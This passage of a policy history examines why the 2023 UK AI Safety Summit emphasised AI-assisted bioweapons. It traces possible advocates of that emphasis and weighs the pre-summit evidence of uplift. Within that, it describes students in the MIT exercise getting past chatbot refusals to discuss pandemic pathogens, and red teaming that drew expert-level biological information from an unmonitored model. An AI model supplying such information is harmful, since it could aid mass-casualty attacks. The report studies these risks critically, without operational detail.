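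Mensch objected to regulating models at all. In a passage that Willison (2023) quoted two weeks after the summit, he compared a language model to a programming language. Governments ban malicious software and strengthen networks against it, but they do not regulate the programming languages used to write it. The comparison works best where defenders can repair the damage. A company can patch its software in days, but vaccinating a population against a new disease takes much longer. A law against biological weapons also will not deter someone who already intends mass murder.

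Other critics attacked the evidence. In *Propaganda or Science*, the pseudonymous blogger 1a3orn checked every citation about biological risk in a policy paper on whether developers should release powerful models openly. The blogger concluded that none gave good evidence for restrictions, because the best were statements by Anthropic based on unpublished data and the rest relied on a single experiment without a control group.

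Several people connected with the research replied in the comments under *Propaganda or Science*. One of the policy paper's co-authors accepted that the criticism of the biological literature was valid. Others pointed out that the paper did not call existing models too dangerous. It proposed that developers assess each model and keep it closed if the risks outweighed the benefits. 1a3orn answered that the paper used predictions about models in the indefinite future to support policies that would start immediately.

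Secrecy made this disagreement hard to resolve, because outsiders cannot check a claim whose evidence is secret, and publishing the evidence might help an attacker. A commenter who worked at SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, noted that specialists often hold evidence they consider too dangerous to publish. 1a3orn agreed, but argued that anyone who wants new laws based on secret information must be especially careful with the reasoning they can make public.

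One of the commenters thought it quite possible that governments would ban open models more capable than GPT-4 within two years because of biological risk. In 2026, people are still arguing about whether to introduce controls. *Examining Anthropic’s proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026), by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, describes Anthropic's proposal to require safety tests for sufficiently powerful models while supporting open release where the risks are limited. The firm warned that limits on access could favour large AI companies, and Mozilla's signatories had much the same concern.

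A mistake in either direction could do great harm. *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released* estimates that releasing open models able to help amateurs significantly would cause about 100,000 more expected deaths a year than keeping such models closed and well protected. Most of that figure comes from a small increase in the chance of a pandemic like COVID-19, which the essay says killed about 30 million people. Raising the annual chance by 0.1 percentage points would add 30,000 expected deaths a year, so reaching 100,000 would take an increase about three times as large, or worse pandemics. The estimate also depends heavily on the number of moderately competent bioterrorists.

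According to the same essay, open release might reduce larger dangers from very powerful AI. If those dangers include loss of control, the two parts of the summit's agenda could call for opposite policies, because restricting open models to prevent biological attacks could also remove a check on more powerful systems.

*Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes a compromise in which developers release models in stages, and only when credible evidence shows that they can manage the risks. This would move the burden of proof to developers, so the lack of good experiments, which 1a3orn saw as a reason not to restrict open models, would become a reason not to release them.

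## Who pressed for the emphasis on biology?

Matt Clifford and Ian Hogarth are the most likely to have pressed for the emphasis on biology. Both helped to shape the summit, and both talked about AI and biological danger either well before or around the time the government made it the example on 4 September 2023. But the government has not said who proposed that example, and participants' later accounts don't settle the question.

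A job title or a grant shows that someone had the chance to influence ministers, not that they did. This section therefore grades each claim as documented if an official record or the person's own words establish it, reported if journalists learned it from sources, and inferred if it rests on dates, roles or similar wording. Most of the roles below are documented, but almost all of the claims about influence are inferred.

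### Matt Clifford and Jonathan Black

Clifford has the clearest public record on biology. While working for Sunak, he also chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a public body that funds ambitious research. In his TalkTV interview in June 2023, he made the remark about weapons recipes and, as The Irish Times reported, also warned that without global regulation there could be "very powerful" systems that people would struggle to control. The government included the same two dangers, misuse and loss of control, in its scope document 16 weeks later, and gave the same two examples of misuse, biological and cyber attacks.

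The match is striking, but many other people worried about the same two risks, so it proves only that the ideas were circulating near the prime minister by early June.

Clifford put the chance that AI would wipe out humanity at "zero" and said that biological or cyber attacks could kill many people but not everyone, according to the technology site Verdict. Headlines presented the interview as a forecast that AI could kill many humans within two years. The IET, a professional body for engineers, reported that he later said the headlines did not reflect his views.

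By November Clifford was more cautious. He told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that it was still an open question whether anyone could use a model to plan a biological attack from end to end, and that the risk from existing models was "relatively low". This is much less alarming than his June remark but does not contradict it, since a recipe is only part of an attack. In *What does the future of AI look like?*, an official question-and-answer page from the week after the summit, he used cyber attacks to illustrate misuse and did not mention biology. Somebody campaigning for an emphasis on biology would probably have mentioned it there, though press officers often draft such texts.

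Besides representing Sunak, he was vice-chair of the Taskforce's advisory board. He told MPs on 8 November that he had "landed" in the science department ten weeks earlier, which puts his arrival around 30 August, less than a week before the release of 4 September. He had been advising Downing Street for months by then and could easily have suggested the example, but it is an inference that he did.

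Jonathan Black, the other representative, was a career official and former deputy national security adviser. His career fits the national security explanation discussed below, but he spoke far less in public than Clifford, and there is no public evidence that he argued for biology in particular.

### Ian Hogarth

The evidence with the clearest date is an interview Hogarth gave for TIME's profile *Ian Hogarth* (2023). He said biosecurity would be a focus of the Taskforce because AI might make it easier to design and synthesise dangerous pathogens. The profile appeared in early September but placed the interview two months after a June announcement, so he probably spoke in August. August falls between the announcement of 7 June and the release of 4 September, the period in which biology entered the agenda.

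Hogarth repeated the point on 7 September, when the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) published its first progress report. He wrote that an AI system that became better at modelling biology could escalate biosecurity threats. Both times, he mentioned cyber attacks first. He also had direct access to Sunak and Donelan, to whom he reported jointly.

Documents therefore show that Hogarth, the Taskforce's chair, had made biology a research priority by about the time ministers made it their public example. That he persuaded them is an inference, and they may equally have given him the priority. There is a small reason to doubt that he supplied the example, since somebody would have had to change it before the release of 4 September. Hogarth talked about designing, synthesising and modelling, which sounds like biological design tools or very capable general systems. The release referred to access to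 information, which is the usual worry about chatbots.

Hogarth was an investor in more than 50 AI companies when he became chair of the Taskforce. He took no salary and agreed to sell his stakes in companies that built foundation models or tools for making them safe. In an April 2023 essay for the Financial Times, he had warned that the race towards "God-like" AI could, at worst, end in the destruction of the human race. The essay explains why he would want governments to take loss of control seriously. It does less to explain the emphasis on biology, which he told TIME was one of the nearer-term risks the Taskforce would study first.

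### Advisers in Downing Street and the science department

Several less visible people were closer to the daily work. Henry de Zoete, Sunak's adviser on AI, led the British approach to AI, including the summit, according to Oxford Martin School's staff profile, *Henry de Zoete*. Such profiles are reliable about jobs but tend to overstate achievements. Trendall (2026), in *Ex-Sunak adviser appointed to DSIT civil service role*, reports that he was a political adviser to Michael Gove, then digital director of the Vote Leave campaign, and later founded companies that helped households cut their bills. Nothing in that career suggests a background in biosecurity. De Zoete must know a good deal about how the agenda took shape. Since March 2026 he has been back in the science department as a part-time adviser on AI and investment.

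Donelan's department recruited Nitarshan Rajkumar in April 2023, when he paused his doctorate, and he was the only frontier AI researcher there when Hogarth arrived in June. Hogarth wrote that Rajkumar had "materially influenced" many of the government's efforts on AI safety. This is one of the few claims of influence from a named insider, but it concerns AI safety in general rather than biology. Both men joined after the March white paper, so neither man's work there explains its mention of "AI biosecurity risks".

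Ollie Ilott, who became the Taskforce's director, had run the prime minister's domestic private office. Before that, he led the Cabinet Office team on COVID strategy during the first year of the pandemic. He probably needed little persuading that an outbreak can paralyse a country, but this is a guess. Another Downing Street private secretary also worked on the summit, but his profile on the OECD's AI website, *Oliver Jones*, does not describe what he advised.

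Before the summit, the government disbanded an independent board of eight experts who had once been expected to hold public bodies to account for their use of algorithms, according to The Record's *British government quietly sacks entire board of independent AI advisers*. Emran Mian, the senior official who gave evidence with Clifford, told MPs that the members' terms had ended. Greg Clark, the committee's chair, answered that governments normally replace people whose terms end. Ministers may not have intended any connection, but this left them with fewer advisers on everyday uses of AI just as the Taskforce was gaining advisers on catastrophic risk.

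### The Taskforce's board and partners

Hogarth named seven members of the advisory board in September 2023. Three were serving national security officials:

- Anne Keast-Butler, director of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency
- Matt Collins, deputy national security adviser for intelligence, defence and security
- Alex van Someren, chief scientific adviser for national security

The others were Clifford, the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Paul Christiano, and Helen Stokes-Lampard, a general practitioner who chaired the Academy of Medical Royal Colleges. Hogarth wanted her to advise on how doctors would use AI. None of the seven specialised in biological weapons or infectious disease. If anybody on the board pressed for biology, it was most likely the security officials, because they could see the government's assessments of terrorist threats. No minutes that would confirm this are public.

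Their membership lasted. A year after the summit, AISI was still thanking Keast-Butler and Collins for their support.

The Taskforce's first partners were also stronger on computers than on biology. It announced a "deep collaboration" with the security firm Trail of Bits on cyber attacks, and work with ARC Evals, which tested whether AI systems could copy themselves and operate independently. Christiano, one of the Taskforce's advisers, had co-founded ARC. None of the partners was devoted to biosecurity. The list did not include SecureBio, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (a London think tank) or the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American body that also works on biological dangers.

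RAND, the American research institute, came closest to pressing for the emphasis on biology. Hogarth planned to work with its researchers Jeff Alstott and Christopher Mouton, and Mouton was leading a study of whether language models help people plan biological attacks. Mian told MPs that before the summit his department had relied on "quite a small set" of outside organisations, which would have given each one more influence. The Taskforce announced the collaboration with RAND three days after the government had first used the biological example. Talks must have begun before the announcement, but nobody has published their date.

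### Biosecurity specialists outside government

Specialists had been making the argument for months. Jonas Sandbrink, then a researcher in Oxford, had circulated a paper over the summer, and its discussion of chatbots resembles the government's sentence of 4 September about access to information. Officials may well have read the paper, but the resemblance is weak evidence that they did, because anyone who thought about chatbots and biology was likely to reach the same point.

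The Centre for Long-Term Resilience is a natural suspect, since it exists to advise the British government on extreme risks and has a team for biosecurity. What it asked for differs from what the summit delivered. Smith, Rose and colleagues, in *How the UK Government should address the misuse risk*, wrote for the Centre after the AI Safety Institute had been set up. They observed that efforts on frontier models were already under way and asked the government to give separate attention to biological design tools:

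- regular assessments of the risk, based on published research and advice from experts
- research into technical safeguards
- guidelines for the developers of the tools

They did not think that the tests used on frontier models would work well for design tools. If the Centre had written the summit's agenda, design tools would probably have featured more prominently. The Centre may still have helped to put biology in general on the agenda, with ministers taking up only half of its case.

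Two other publications came too late to influence the government's choice, which it had made by 4 September. The NTI released its report on AI and the life sciences in the week of the summit, after interviews with more than 30 experts, according to the University of Birmingham's *AI could be used to develop bioweapons if not regulated urgently*. The Government Office for Science, which advises ministers on evidence, published a paper on the future risks of frontier AI in late October. The people who wrote these publications may still have advised officials privately before 4 September.

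The Oxford and Cambridge academics whose work for the Taskforce is documented were machine-learning researchers. Yarin Gal of Oxford became its research director, and David Krueger of Cambridge helped plan its research before the summit. Krueger worked on AI alignment, so he had expertise in loss of control. Nothing suggests that either man argued for the emphasis on biology.

### The AI companies

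Of the three companies that Sunak met in May, Anthropic made the most specific public warning. On 25 July 2023 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told a US Senate subcommittee that within two or three years AI might enable many more people to carry out large biological attacks. Two months later, Stacey and Milmo reported much the same fear among people around Sunak and linked it to talks with technology executives. Amodei's testimony is on record, but the link to British officials rests on reporting that gives no names. The idea that Amodei in particular was the source of their fear is an inference from the similar wording.

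Sunak, not the company executives, raised the dangers of AI at the May meeting in Downing Street, according to the most detailed account of it, TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025). The article relied on two unnamed people with knowledge of the meeting. They said that after a polite conversation about the economy, Sunak surprised the executives by asking why they had signed a declaration that compared the dangers of AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

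The Center for AI Safety published that declaration on 30 May, six days after the 24 May meeting, so Sunak might have seen it in advance, or the sources might have confused two conversations. The account also does not mention AI-assisted biological attacks. If the sources remembered correctly, it does suggest that Sunak was worried before the executives tried to alarm him.

The companies had bargaining power. Officials asked them for the "weights" of their models, the numbers that make up the trained network, so that the government could examine the models more deeply. TIME reported that the companies refused, and that the government dropped the request once it was clear that testing through a chat interface would be enough. It also reported that officials thought it more important to stay on good terms with the companies. In November, Clifford told MPs that the government was not asking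 for weights "at this stage" because its tests did not need them, but he did not mention the earlier request. Because the government depended on the companies for access, it had reason to listen to them, including on biology.

Critics suspected the companies of "regulatory capture", where an industry bends regulation to its own advantage, in this case by encouraging rules that only the largest firms can afford. Clifford rejected this before the committee, saying the summit had asked for more scrutiny of a handful of very large companies and had left small firms alone. This fairly describes what the companies agreed to at Bletchley, which was voluntary and applied to nine of them. It does not fully address the concern about influence, because a firm can accept some scrutiny today in the hope of shaping the law later. But warnings about cyber attacks or loss of control would have served that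 purpose as well as warnings about bioweapons, so regulatory capture would not by itself explain the emphasis on biology.

### The dispute about effective altruism

Much of the press coverage in 2023 described effective altruism as the common influence behind the advisers, the researchers and some of the companies. Members of this movement try to use evidence and reasoning to do as much good as possible. Many of them give special weight to catastrophes that could kill a large part of humanity, and so to both AI and engineered pandemics. A related school, longtermism, holds that the interests of future generations should count heavily in decisions made today.

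The funding is easiest to trace in the United States. The Daily Beast, drawing partly on Politico's reporting, wrote that RAND had taken $25 million from Open Philanthropy, a foundation backed by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It also claimed that RAND had heavily shaped President Biden's executive order on AI. RAND's influence could have reached the British government too. RAND was a partner of the British Taskforce, and Clifford told MPs that his team had spoken to the White House weekly and then daily before the summit. He noted that the order used a "very similar vocabulary" of risks, including misuse and control.

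Each step is documented or reported, but the conclusion that the foundation's money put biology on the British agenda is a tenuous inference. A grant to RAND does not show that the foundation chose RAND's findings. The two governments talk every day, so either could have picked up the similar vocabulary from the other. The order also came out at the end of October, long after Britain had settled on its example.

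Complaints in Britain also usually did not address the choice of biology, and neither did the open letter to Sunak. Gill, in *Rishi Sunak's AI summit is a bold gamble*, written for the Institute for Government a week before the event, recorded criticism of the summit's "narrow cast list" and "doom-laden focus", though he credited Sunak with trying to lead. The Record reported that critics were uneasy about headline-grabbing existential concerns.

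Mian answered them after the summit. He called the supposed division between civil society groups concerned with present harms and technical organisations concerned with existential ones "massively oversold", and said the published guest list included groups of both kinds. The list supports his claim about who attended in November, but it doesn't show who had been consulted in August.

Members of the effective altruism movement had worked on AI and on pandemics for years, often through the same funders, so they were unusually ready to connect the two when chatbots improved. But the scope document is weak evidence that they shaped the agenda, because it contained roughly what one would expect from either people in that movement or security officials who had never heard of it.

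The argument has continued, with higher stakes but little new evidence about Bletchley. Fortune (2025) reported that in November 2025 David Sacks, then Donald Trump's adviser on AI, accused Open Philanthropy of buying a global publicity campaign about "Godlike" AI. He cited a poll in which 83% of people in China thought the benefits of AI outweighed the harms, compared with 39% in the United States. That gap cannot measure the effect of anyone's grants, because countries can differ over AI for many reasons, including trust in government and what newspapers may print. Fortune also printed a reply defending the funding as support for "thoughtful nonpartisan work" on managing the risks and gaining the benefits. Sacks had his own interest in the debate, as a venture capitalist who wanted light regulation.

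AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) makes a more careful criticism. The campaign group takes long-term risks seriously, but it argues that effective altruism and longtermism receive "outsized resources" because they suit the ambitions of Silicon Valley. On that view, funding determines which experts have time to write papers and meet officials, so officials hear more about some dangers than others without anyone needing to give orders. Funding could plausibly have favoured biology in this way in 2023, but the effect would be very hard to detect in any single decision.

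### The national security explanation

The British government may have needed no outside encouragement. States have planned for biological attacks for decades, and Britain had a Biological Security Strategy, a counter-terrorism system and recent experience of a pandemic. Once officials noticed that chatbots could answer questions about biology, they had good reason to ask whether terrorists might benefit.

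The dates give this explanation some support. The March white paper mentioned AI biosecurity before Hogarth or Rajkumar had arrived. The Cabinet Office, where Collins was deputy national security adviser, published the biological strategy in June, and by September he sat on the Taskforce's board. These events are all documented, and this explanation requires fewer steps than the one involving American foundations.

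Clifford gave MPs another reason for officials to care about biology. He said private companies could not test properly for the most extreme risks because they lacked knowledge of the worst "cyber, bio and other threats". The state had that knowledge, much of it secret. On biology, therefore, a government with no frontier model of its own could contribute something the companies needed, which justified giving officials access to models before release. A new team looking for a purpose would have found that attractive, as would Sunak, who told reporters at the end of the summit that companies should not mark their own homework.

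Ciaran Martin, a former head of the National Cyber Security Centre, reached the same list of worries without believing that the world was going to end. He attended the first day at Bletchley and wrote about it in the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists*. He counted himself among the "securo-pragmatists", who think AI is mostly beneficial but creates a number of separate, manageable problems. One problem he foresaw was that AI might increase access to dangerous biological weapons. He had already left government and was writing after the summit, so his account is evidence of how such people think, but not of what they advised in August.

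The June strategy counts against the security explanation in its simple form, because it treated AI mainly as a source of protection. If the government's biosecurity officials had been alarmed about chatbots, their own strategy was the obvious place to say so. However, they had probably drafted much of it before anybody had tried the newest models.

The second difficulty is that security officials left to themselves would surely have chosen cyber attack as the first example, or at least mentioned it alongside biology. Keast-Butler's agency, GCHQ, had deep expertise in computer security, the Taskforce had its most developed partnership in that field, and both Hogarth and Martin put cyber attacks ahead of biological ones. A biosecurity specialist or a political adviser seems more likely than the director of GCHQ to have preferred the less familiar danger.

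Martin also gave a warning that makes security officials seem even less likely advocates of a focus on catastrophe. He wrote that governments had once overemphasised the danger of a "Cyber 9/11" and so neglected the ordinary software flaws that let criminals and hostile states steal data every day. He feared that hype about human extinction would lead governments to repeat the mistake.

The explanations can be combined. Outside researchers could have supplied the specific argument about chatbots, security officials could have recognised a threat they already planned for, and a political adviser could have seen that voters would understand it. The Taskforce, which had direct access to Sunak, brought the first two groups together on one board, with Clifford as vice-chair. This combined account fits the dates better than any of the explanations alone. But it is an inference, and it could be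 adjusted to fit almost any new evidence, which is a reason to be a little suspicious of it.

### Which records could settle it

The important documents are those officials wrote between June and early September 2023. The table shows how readers could use each kind to tell whether outside experts and companies pressed for the emphasis on biology or security officials chose it themselves.

| Record | Would point to outside experts or companies | Would point to security officials |
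|---|---|---|
| Drafts of the 4 September release | Clifford, Hogarth or an outside adviser adds the biosecurity phrase | The Cabinet Office or a security agency adds it |
| Briefing for the May meeting | Biology appears only in material from the companies | Officials list biological misuse before they meet them |
| Minutes of the Taskforce's board | AI researchers propose the work on biology | Security members propose it |
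| Letters and emails with RAND, think tanks and companies | Officials adopt their wording before 4 September | Officials already have their own wording |
| Threat assessments from early 2023 | No interest in AI and biology | Concern that predates the summit |

Drafts would be most useful, since they would show who added the words and when. Board minutes might help less, because Hogarth did not announce the board until 7 September and its members may have advised him informally before then.

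Government departments publish lists of ministers' meetings with outside organisations, but they usually give the purpose in a few words, such as a discussion of AI. The lists can establish that a meeting took place, but rarely what anyone argued. Memoirs or interviews by Sunak, Clifford, de Zoete or Hogarth could supply that detail, though people tend to remember their own part as larger than it was. TIME's 2025 account comes closest so far. It covers the May meeting and the negotiations over access, but does not explain the choice of biology.

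Freedom-of-information law makes evidence of outside lobbying more likely to come out than evidence that an intelligence official raised the subject first. The science department has answered a request about what the summit cost, and officials' emails with a think tank or a company can also be requested, though advice on policy can be withheld. Information from GCHQ and the other security agencies is entirely exempt. If a released email showed a think tank urging ministers in July 2023 to talk about biology, it would not rule out the possibility that the security agencies had told them the same thing in May.

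## What evidence of AI uplift existed before the summit?

By October 2023 the public evidence consisted of one classroom exercise with chatbots, a few demonstrations in chemistry, expert opinion, and tests that AI companies and RAND had described only in outline. It showed that chatbots could discuss dangerous biology in some detail. But none of the researchers had published a comparison of people using a chatbot with people using only a search engine, so nobody could say how much more the chatbots helped.

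### Demonstrations in chemistry

The best-known early experiment involved poisons rather than diseases. The organisers of a Swiss conference on chemical and biological threats invited Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, an American company that uses AI to search for new drugs, to explain how someone might misuse its technology. Sean Ekins, the chief executive, and three co-authors admitted in *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery* (2022) that they had never thought about this before.

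The company's software proposes new molecules, and separate models score each one. Molecules ordinarily score well for predicted activity against the disease and badly for predicted toxicity. For the conference, the team rewarded predicted toxicity instead and steered the search towards a known nerve agent. The software generated 40,000 molecules that met the team's threshold in under six hours. They included the nerve agent itself and other known chemical weapons, although the researchers had not entered the agent's exact structure, according to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*. The models predicted that many of the new molecules would be even more toxic.

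Nobody made any of these molecules, as King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022) points out, so their toxicity remained a prediction. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of cancer drug research, treats the experiment as evidence of how easily people can redirect such software, not of what the molecules would do.

Some specialists thought even the easy redirection was unremarkable. In a reply written a few weeks after the paper appeared, von Csefalvay (2022), in *A different shade of grey*, said that anyone who designed drugs by computer already knew they could reverse the scoring. He had three further objections:

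- No model could reliably judge whether a molecule was practical or affordable to make.
- A usable weapon needs other properties besides toxicity, such as the right degree of stability.
- States that want nerve agents already have effective ones, so they gain little from new designs.

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, told Scientific American that what seemed possible in theory had repeatedly failed in practice in past weapons programmes. She thought regulation could be premature without evidence that the technology readily helped people develop weapons. Elana Fertig of Johns Hopkins University thought that generating many candidates quickly could still speed up the process.

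Fertig's concern matters only if a shortage of candidate molecules was keeping someone from making a weapon. Von Csefalvay gives good reasons to think this was not the case for nerve agents. His argument is weaker for biology, because biological design tools might eventually produce pathogens worse than any in nature, as Sandbrink feared.

The experiment therefore provides little evidence about the danger the government described in September 2023. Professionals used a narrow tool in the experiment, while the government was worried about wider access to biological information. News coverage made the two easier to confuse. King's College London used "biochemical weapons" in its headline, and Scientific American's article moved between chemical weapons and bioweapons.

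Two projects from April 2023 were closer to frontier AI because they used language models to operate other software. In *Emergent autonomous scientific research capabilities of large language models*, Boiko, MacKnight and Gomes (2023) examined whether a model could carry out research, not just describe it. Their system combined a planning module with others that searched the web, read technical documentation and ran code. It could also use a cloud laboratory, where customers run automated experiments remotely. The second project, ChemCrow, connected a language model to a set of chemistry tools. Small academic groups built both systems, so this kind of work did not require a frontier company's resources.

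The three researchers also ran some safety studies on a computer. They withheld their data, code and prompts because of safety concerns, which was responsible but made the work harder for outsiders to check.

Neither project studied uplift. Specialists demonstrated systems they had built themselves, and they didn't test whether a beginner could do more with the systems than without them. Success in chemistry also doesn't show that the same approach would work with living material, which is often less predictable. The projects mattered mainly as a sign of where the technology was going. Sandbrink noted that secrecy had made it hard for past weapons programmes to coordinate large teams. If software could do some of a team's work, a small group might attempt a project that once needed many people.

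### The MIT classroom exercise

The most influential study of chatbots and biology before the summit was *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, 2023). ("Dual-use" technology can do both good and harm.) It described a one-hour exercise in a course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which tested whether chatbots would help people without scientific training to cause a pandemic.

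Non-scientist students and instructors formed three groups of three or four, which excluded anyone with graduate training in science. Each group used one computer to question GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Bing, Bard and several open models, and participants could also use search engines on their own devices. At the end of the hour each group reported what it had found, and the researchers wrote their paper from these reports.

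The chatbots suggested four pathogens that might cause a pandemic, explained in general terms how scientists produce such agents, and answered questions about materials and equipment. Two groups got around occasional refusals, and the third met none. Soice and colleagues concluded that once scientists had credibly identified an agent able to cause a pandemic, language models would put it within reach of many more people, including those with almost no laboratory experience.

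That conclusion is much stronger than the evidence for it. Later in the paper, the researchers wrote that chatbots could not yet guide a non-expert through reliably causing a pandemic. They called the work a "qualitative classroom exercise" and acknowledged that they had not registered a plan in advance or kept detailed records.

The most serious weakness is that no group worked with search engines alone. The chatbots directed students to published papers that a determined student might have found through an ordinary search. Soice and colleagues thought the published instructions were so detailed that a chatbot hardly needed to explain them. They meant this as a warning, but it suggests that most of the useful information was already available and that the chatbot mainly saved search time.

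The participants were also unusual. They had already heard experts discuss deliberate pandemics on the course, and the researchers described them as highly intelligent. They knew roughly what to ask, which a beginner might have to learn from the chatbot.

Nobody tested whether the students could use the answers, either. They did no laboratory work and did not have time to go through a procedure step by step. In one case the chatbots left out an important technical requirement. The researchers noticed, but a beginner probably would not have, and might have wasted months on a plan that could not work.

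The blogger 1a3orn fairly criticized policy writers for relying on this one uncontrolled experiment. Even Sandbrink, who was usually careful, wrote that language models had "enabled" the students to identify pathogens and ways to obtain them. The experiment had no comparison group, so he could not know whether the students would have done as well without the models.

Soice and colleagues answered some of these objections in their paper. They wrote that the chatbots were not merely producing plausible nonsense, because the suggested pathogens and methods were largely those an expert would have chosen. They also thought the plans would probably fail, mainly because scientists had not publicly identified a pathogen both dangerous enough and practical enough to make, but said future research might remove that obstacle.

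The first reply is convincing about accuracy. The second makes the claim about chatbots depend on a prediction about virology, that someone will publish a suitable pathogen. If nobody does, the accessibility that the researchers feared may never arrive, however good chatbots become.

Two of the researchers behind the exercise worked at SecureBio. A SecureBio commenter had appealed to unpublished evidence in responding to 1a3orn, but that appeal cannot strengthen this paper. The researchers justified publishing more modestly, saying they had found the results worrying enough to alert people who could do something about them. The exercise succeeded as a warning that existing safeguards were weak, because three small groups were enough to establish that chatbots would discuss these subjects with strangers.

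They proposed that outside specialists examine every new language model larger than GPT-3 before its public release, and that developers remove the most dangerous publications from training data. They estimated that these made up less than 1% of the papers in PubMed, the main database of biomedical research. They accepted that models would then be less useful to virologists, but dismissed the lost benefit as distant and theoretical. Virologists also develop defences against pandemics, so the loss could be more serious than the small percentage suggests.

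### Expert judgement

Experiments were scarce, so much of the case rested on specialists' reading of history. In the current version of his paper, revised since it first circulated, Sandbrink considers how a chatbot might have helped people who tried and failed to make biological weapons. His main example is Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese doomsday cult. One hypothesis is that the cult failed because its lead scientist, who had a doctorate in virology, misunderstood a basic fact about the material he was working with. ChatGPT readily explained this fact when Sandbrink asked.

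The example is suggestive, but Sandbrink had the benefit of hindsight. He knew which mistake to ask about, whereas the cult's scientist might never have realised that he needed to ask. In another project, the scientist had the relevant written instructions and still could not make the procedure work. Sandbrink thought that an AI laboratory assistant might have helped the scientist find the fault. But the scientist may just as plausibly have lacked practical skill, in which case more text would have done little for him. Sandbrink called the importance of tacit knowledge a "crucial open question".

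Tests with beginners are useful for evaluating chatbots, but they reveal little about biological design tools, which mostly help groups that already have skill and money. Sandbrink thought these groups might include governments. Some states had built biological weapons but not used them, partly because their effects were hard to predict. A tool that made those effects more predictable could make the weapons more attractive. Exercises with students could not measure that risk, and no public study before the summit tried to measure it with professionals.

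Sandbrink considered chatbots the more urgent problem, because they were already available and their abilities might grow quickly and unpredictably. He thought the risks from design tools were less well defined and that the tools were improving more gradually. He also observed that biosecurity had become a "concrete instantiation" of the wider risks of AI, and thought it could prompt governments to adopt more general rules. This observation helps to explain biology's place on the summit's agenda.

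The Nuclear Threat Initiative gathered a wider range of opinion. For its report *The Convergence of Artificial Intelligence and the Life Sciences* (2023), Sarah Carter, Nicole Wheeler and their colleagues interviewed more than 30 experts. They asked what AI could do now or soon to help engineer living systems, what this meant for security, and how governments could prevent misuse without losing the benefits.

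NTI reported that specialists in AI and the life sciences disagreed about both the level of risk and which tools posed the greatest risk, but it still called for urgent action. The interviews are evidence of what experts believed, and in 2023 those experts had the same few experiments to go on as everyone else. Some may also have seen confidential test results, which would make their opinions better informed but no easier to check.

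### Red teaming and the two-to-three-year forecast

The companies had tested their own models and published their conclusions but little data. Before releasing GPT-4 in March 2023, OpenAI carried out what Sandbrink called a prototype of a pre-release evaluation for dangerous abilities. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation*, published after the summit, cited the company's own report on GPT-4, the MIT exercise and several other papers from 2023 as evidence that people could get language models to share information relevant to creating biological threats. OpenAI also argued that risk should be measured by improvement over existing resources, which the MIT exercise had not measured.

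Anthropic gave the fullest account of a company's tests. Its *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023), published on 26 July, reports that biosecurity experts spent more than 150 hours over six months trying to get harmful biological information from the company's model. They used a version without the monitoring that applied to the public one, and Anthropic developed numerical tests based on their knowledge. For one person, 150 hours is about four weeks of full-time work, far more than the students' single hour but still modest for a question of this importance.

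The experts found that the model sometimes produced accurate and detailed information at an expert's level. This was infrequent in most of the areas they studied but more frequent in others. Larger models did better than smaller ones. Anthropic concluded that a model without safeguards could help an attacker work faster than with the internet alone and do things the attacker could not otherwise do. It judged both effects "likely small today, but growing relatively fast".

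The company mentioned the internet but had not yet tested how much faster people would work with a language model than with a search engine. In the same post, it called that experiment "very important" future research. Its estimate of a small effect was therefore expert judgement. Experts are good at telling whether an answer is correct, but they already know which questions to ask. Beginners lack both skills, so the tests could show what information the model could provide but not how much of it a beginner could use.

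The day before Anthropic published this account, its chief executive presented the findings to a US Senate subcommittee. In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, Amodei (2023) said that existing systems could fill in some of the difficult steps in producing a biological weapon, "but incompletely and unreliably". He saw a "substantial risk" that they would be able to fill in all the missing pieces within two to three years. This forecast assumed that nobody introduced adequate safeguards, and it concerned what AI systems could do, not whether an attack would take place by 2026.

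Amodei based the forecast on how fast AI was improving. He proposed a rough measure of a system's power:

power = number of chips used in training × speed of the chips × efficiency of the algorithms

By his figures, the number of chips was growing two- to fivefold each year, their speed was doubling every one to two years, and algorithms were becoming about twice as efficient each year. Multiplying the lowest figures gives annual growth of 2 × 1.4 × 2, or nearly 6-fold, and multiplying the highest gives 5 × 2 × 2, or 20-fold. The total would grow about 32-fold over two years at the lower rate, or 8,000-fold over three years at the higher rate.

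This range is very wide, and even an exact figure would not be enough to forecast biological ability, because the formula measures only what developers put into a model. A forecast also requires knowing how much better a model becomes at the missing steps when its inputs grow 32-fold or 8,000-fold. Anthropic had seen larger models do better, but it did not publish the results others would need to estimate this improvement. Some steps might also depend on skills that no amount of training on text can supply.

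Amodei offered senators a more detailed private briefing, and said that the American officials and private research institutes his company had recently briefed all found the results "disquieting". Their reaction deserves some weight, because they saw more than the public did. But they heard the evidence from the company that had produced it, and Amodei did not say that any of them had repeated the tests. He also noted that Jason Matheny, the head of RAND, had raised similar concerns with the Senate in March.

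His forecast also served his company's interests in some ways, since he wanted Congress to require strict safety testing, in which Anthropic already specialised. But he also told the senators that strict standards might lead to a "substantial slowdown" in AI development, which would affect Anthropic too.

In October 2023, shortly before the summit, RAND published an interim report, *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*. In it, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2023) used red teaming to study whether language models could help someone plan a biological attack. They found that the models could generate worrying text, but left its effect on a real operation to future research. DailyAI, a news site, quoted a line from the report that language models "could assist in the planning and execution of a biological attack".

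The word "could" made the quoted sentence a claim about possibility, compatible with a large effect, a trivial one, or none beyond what a search engine provides. RAND had no reason to claim more at that stage, since it had labelled the findings preliminary, but the sentence sounds alarming without that label.

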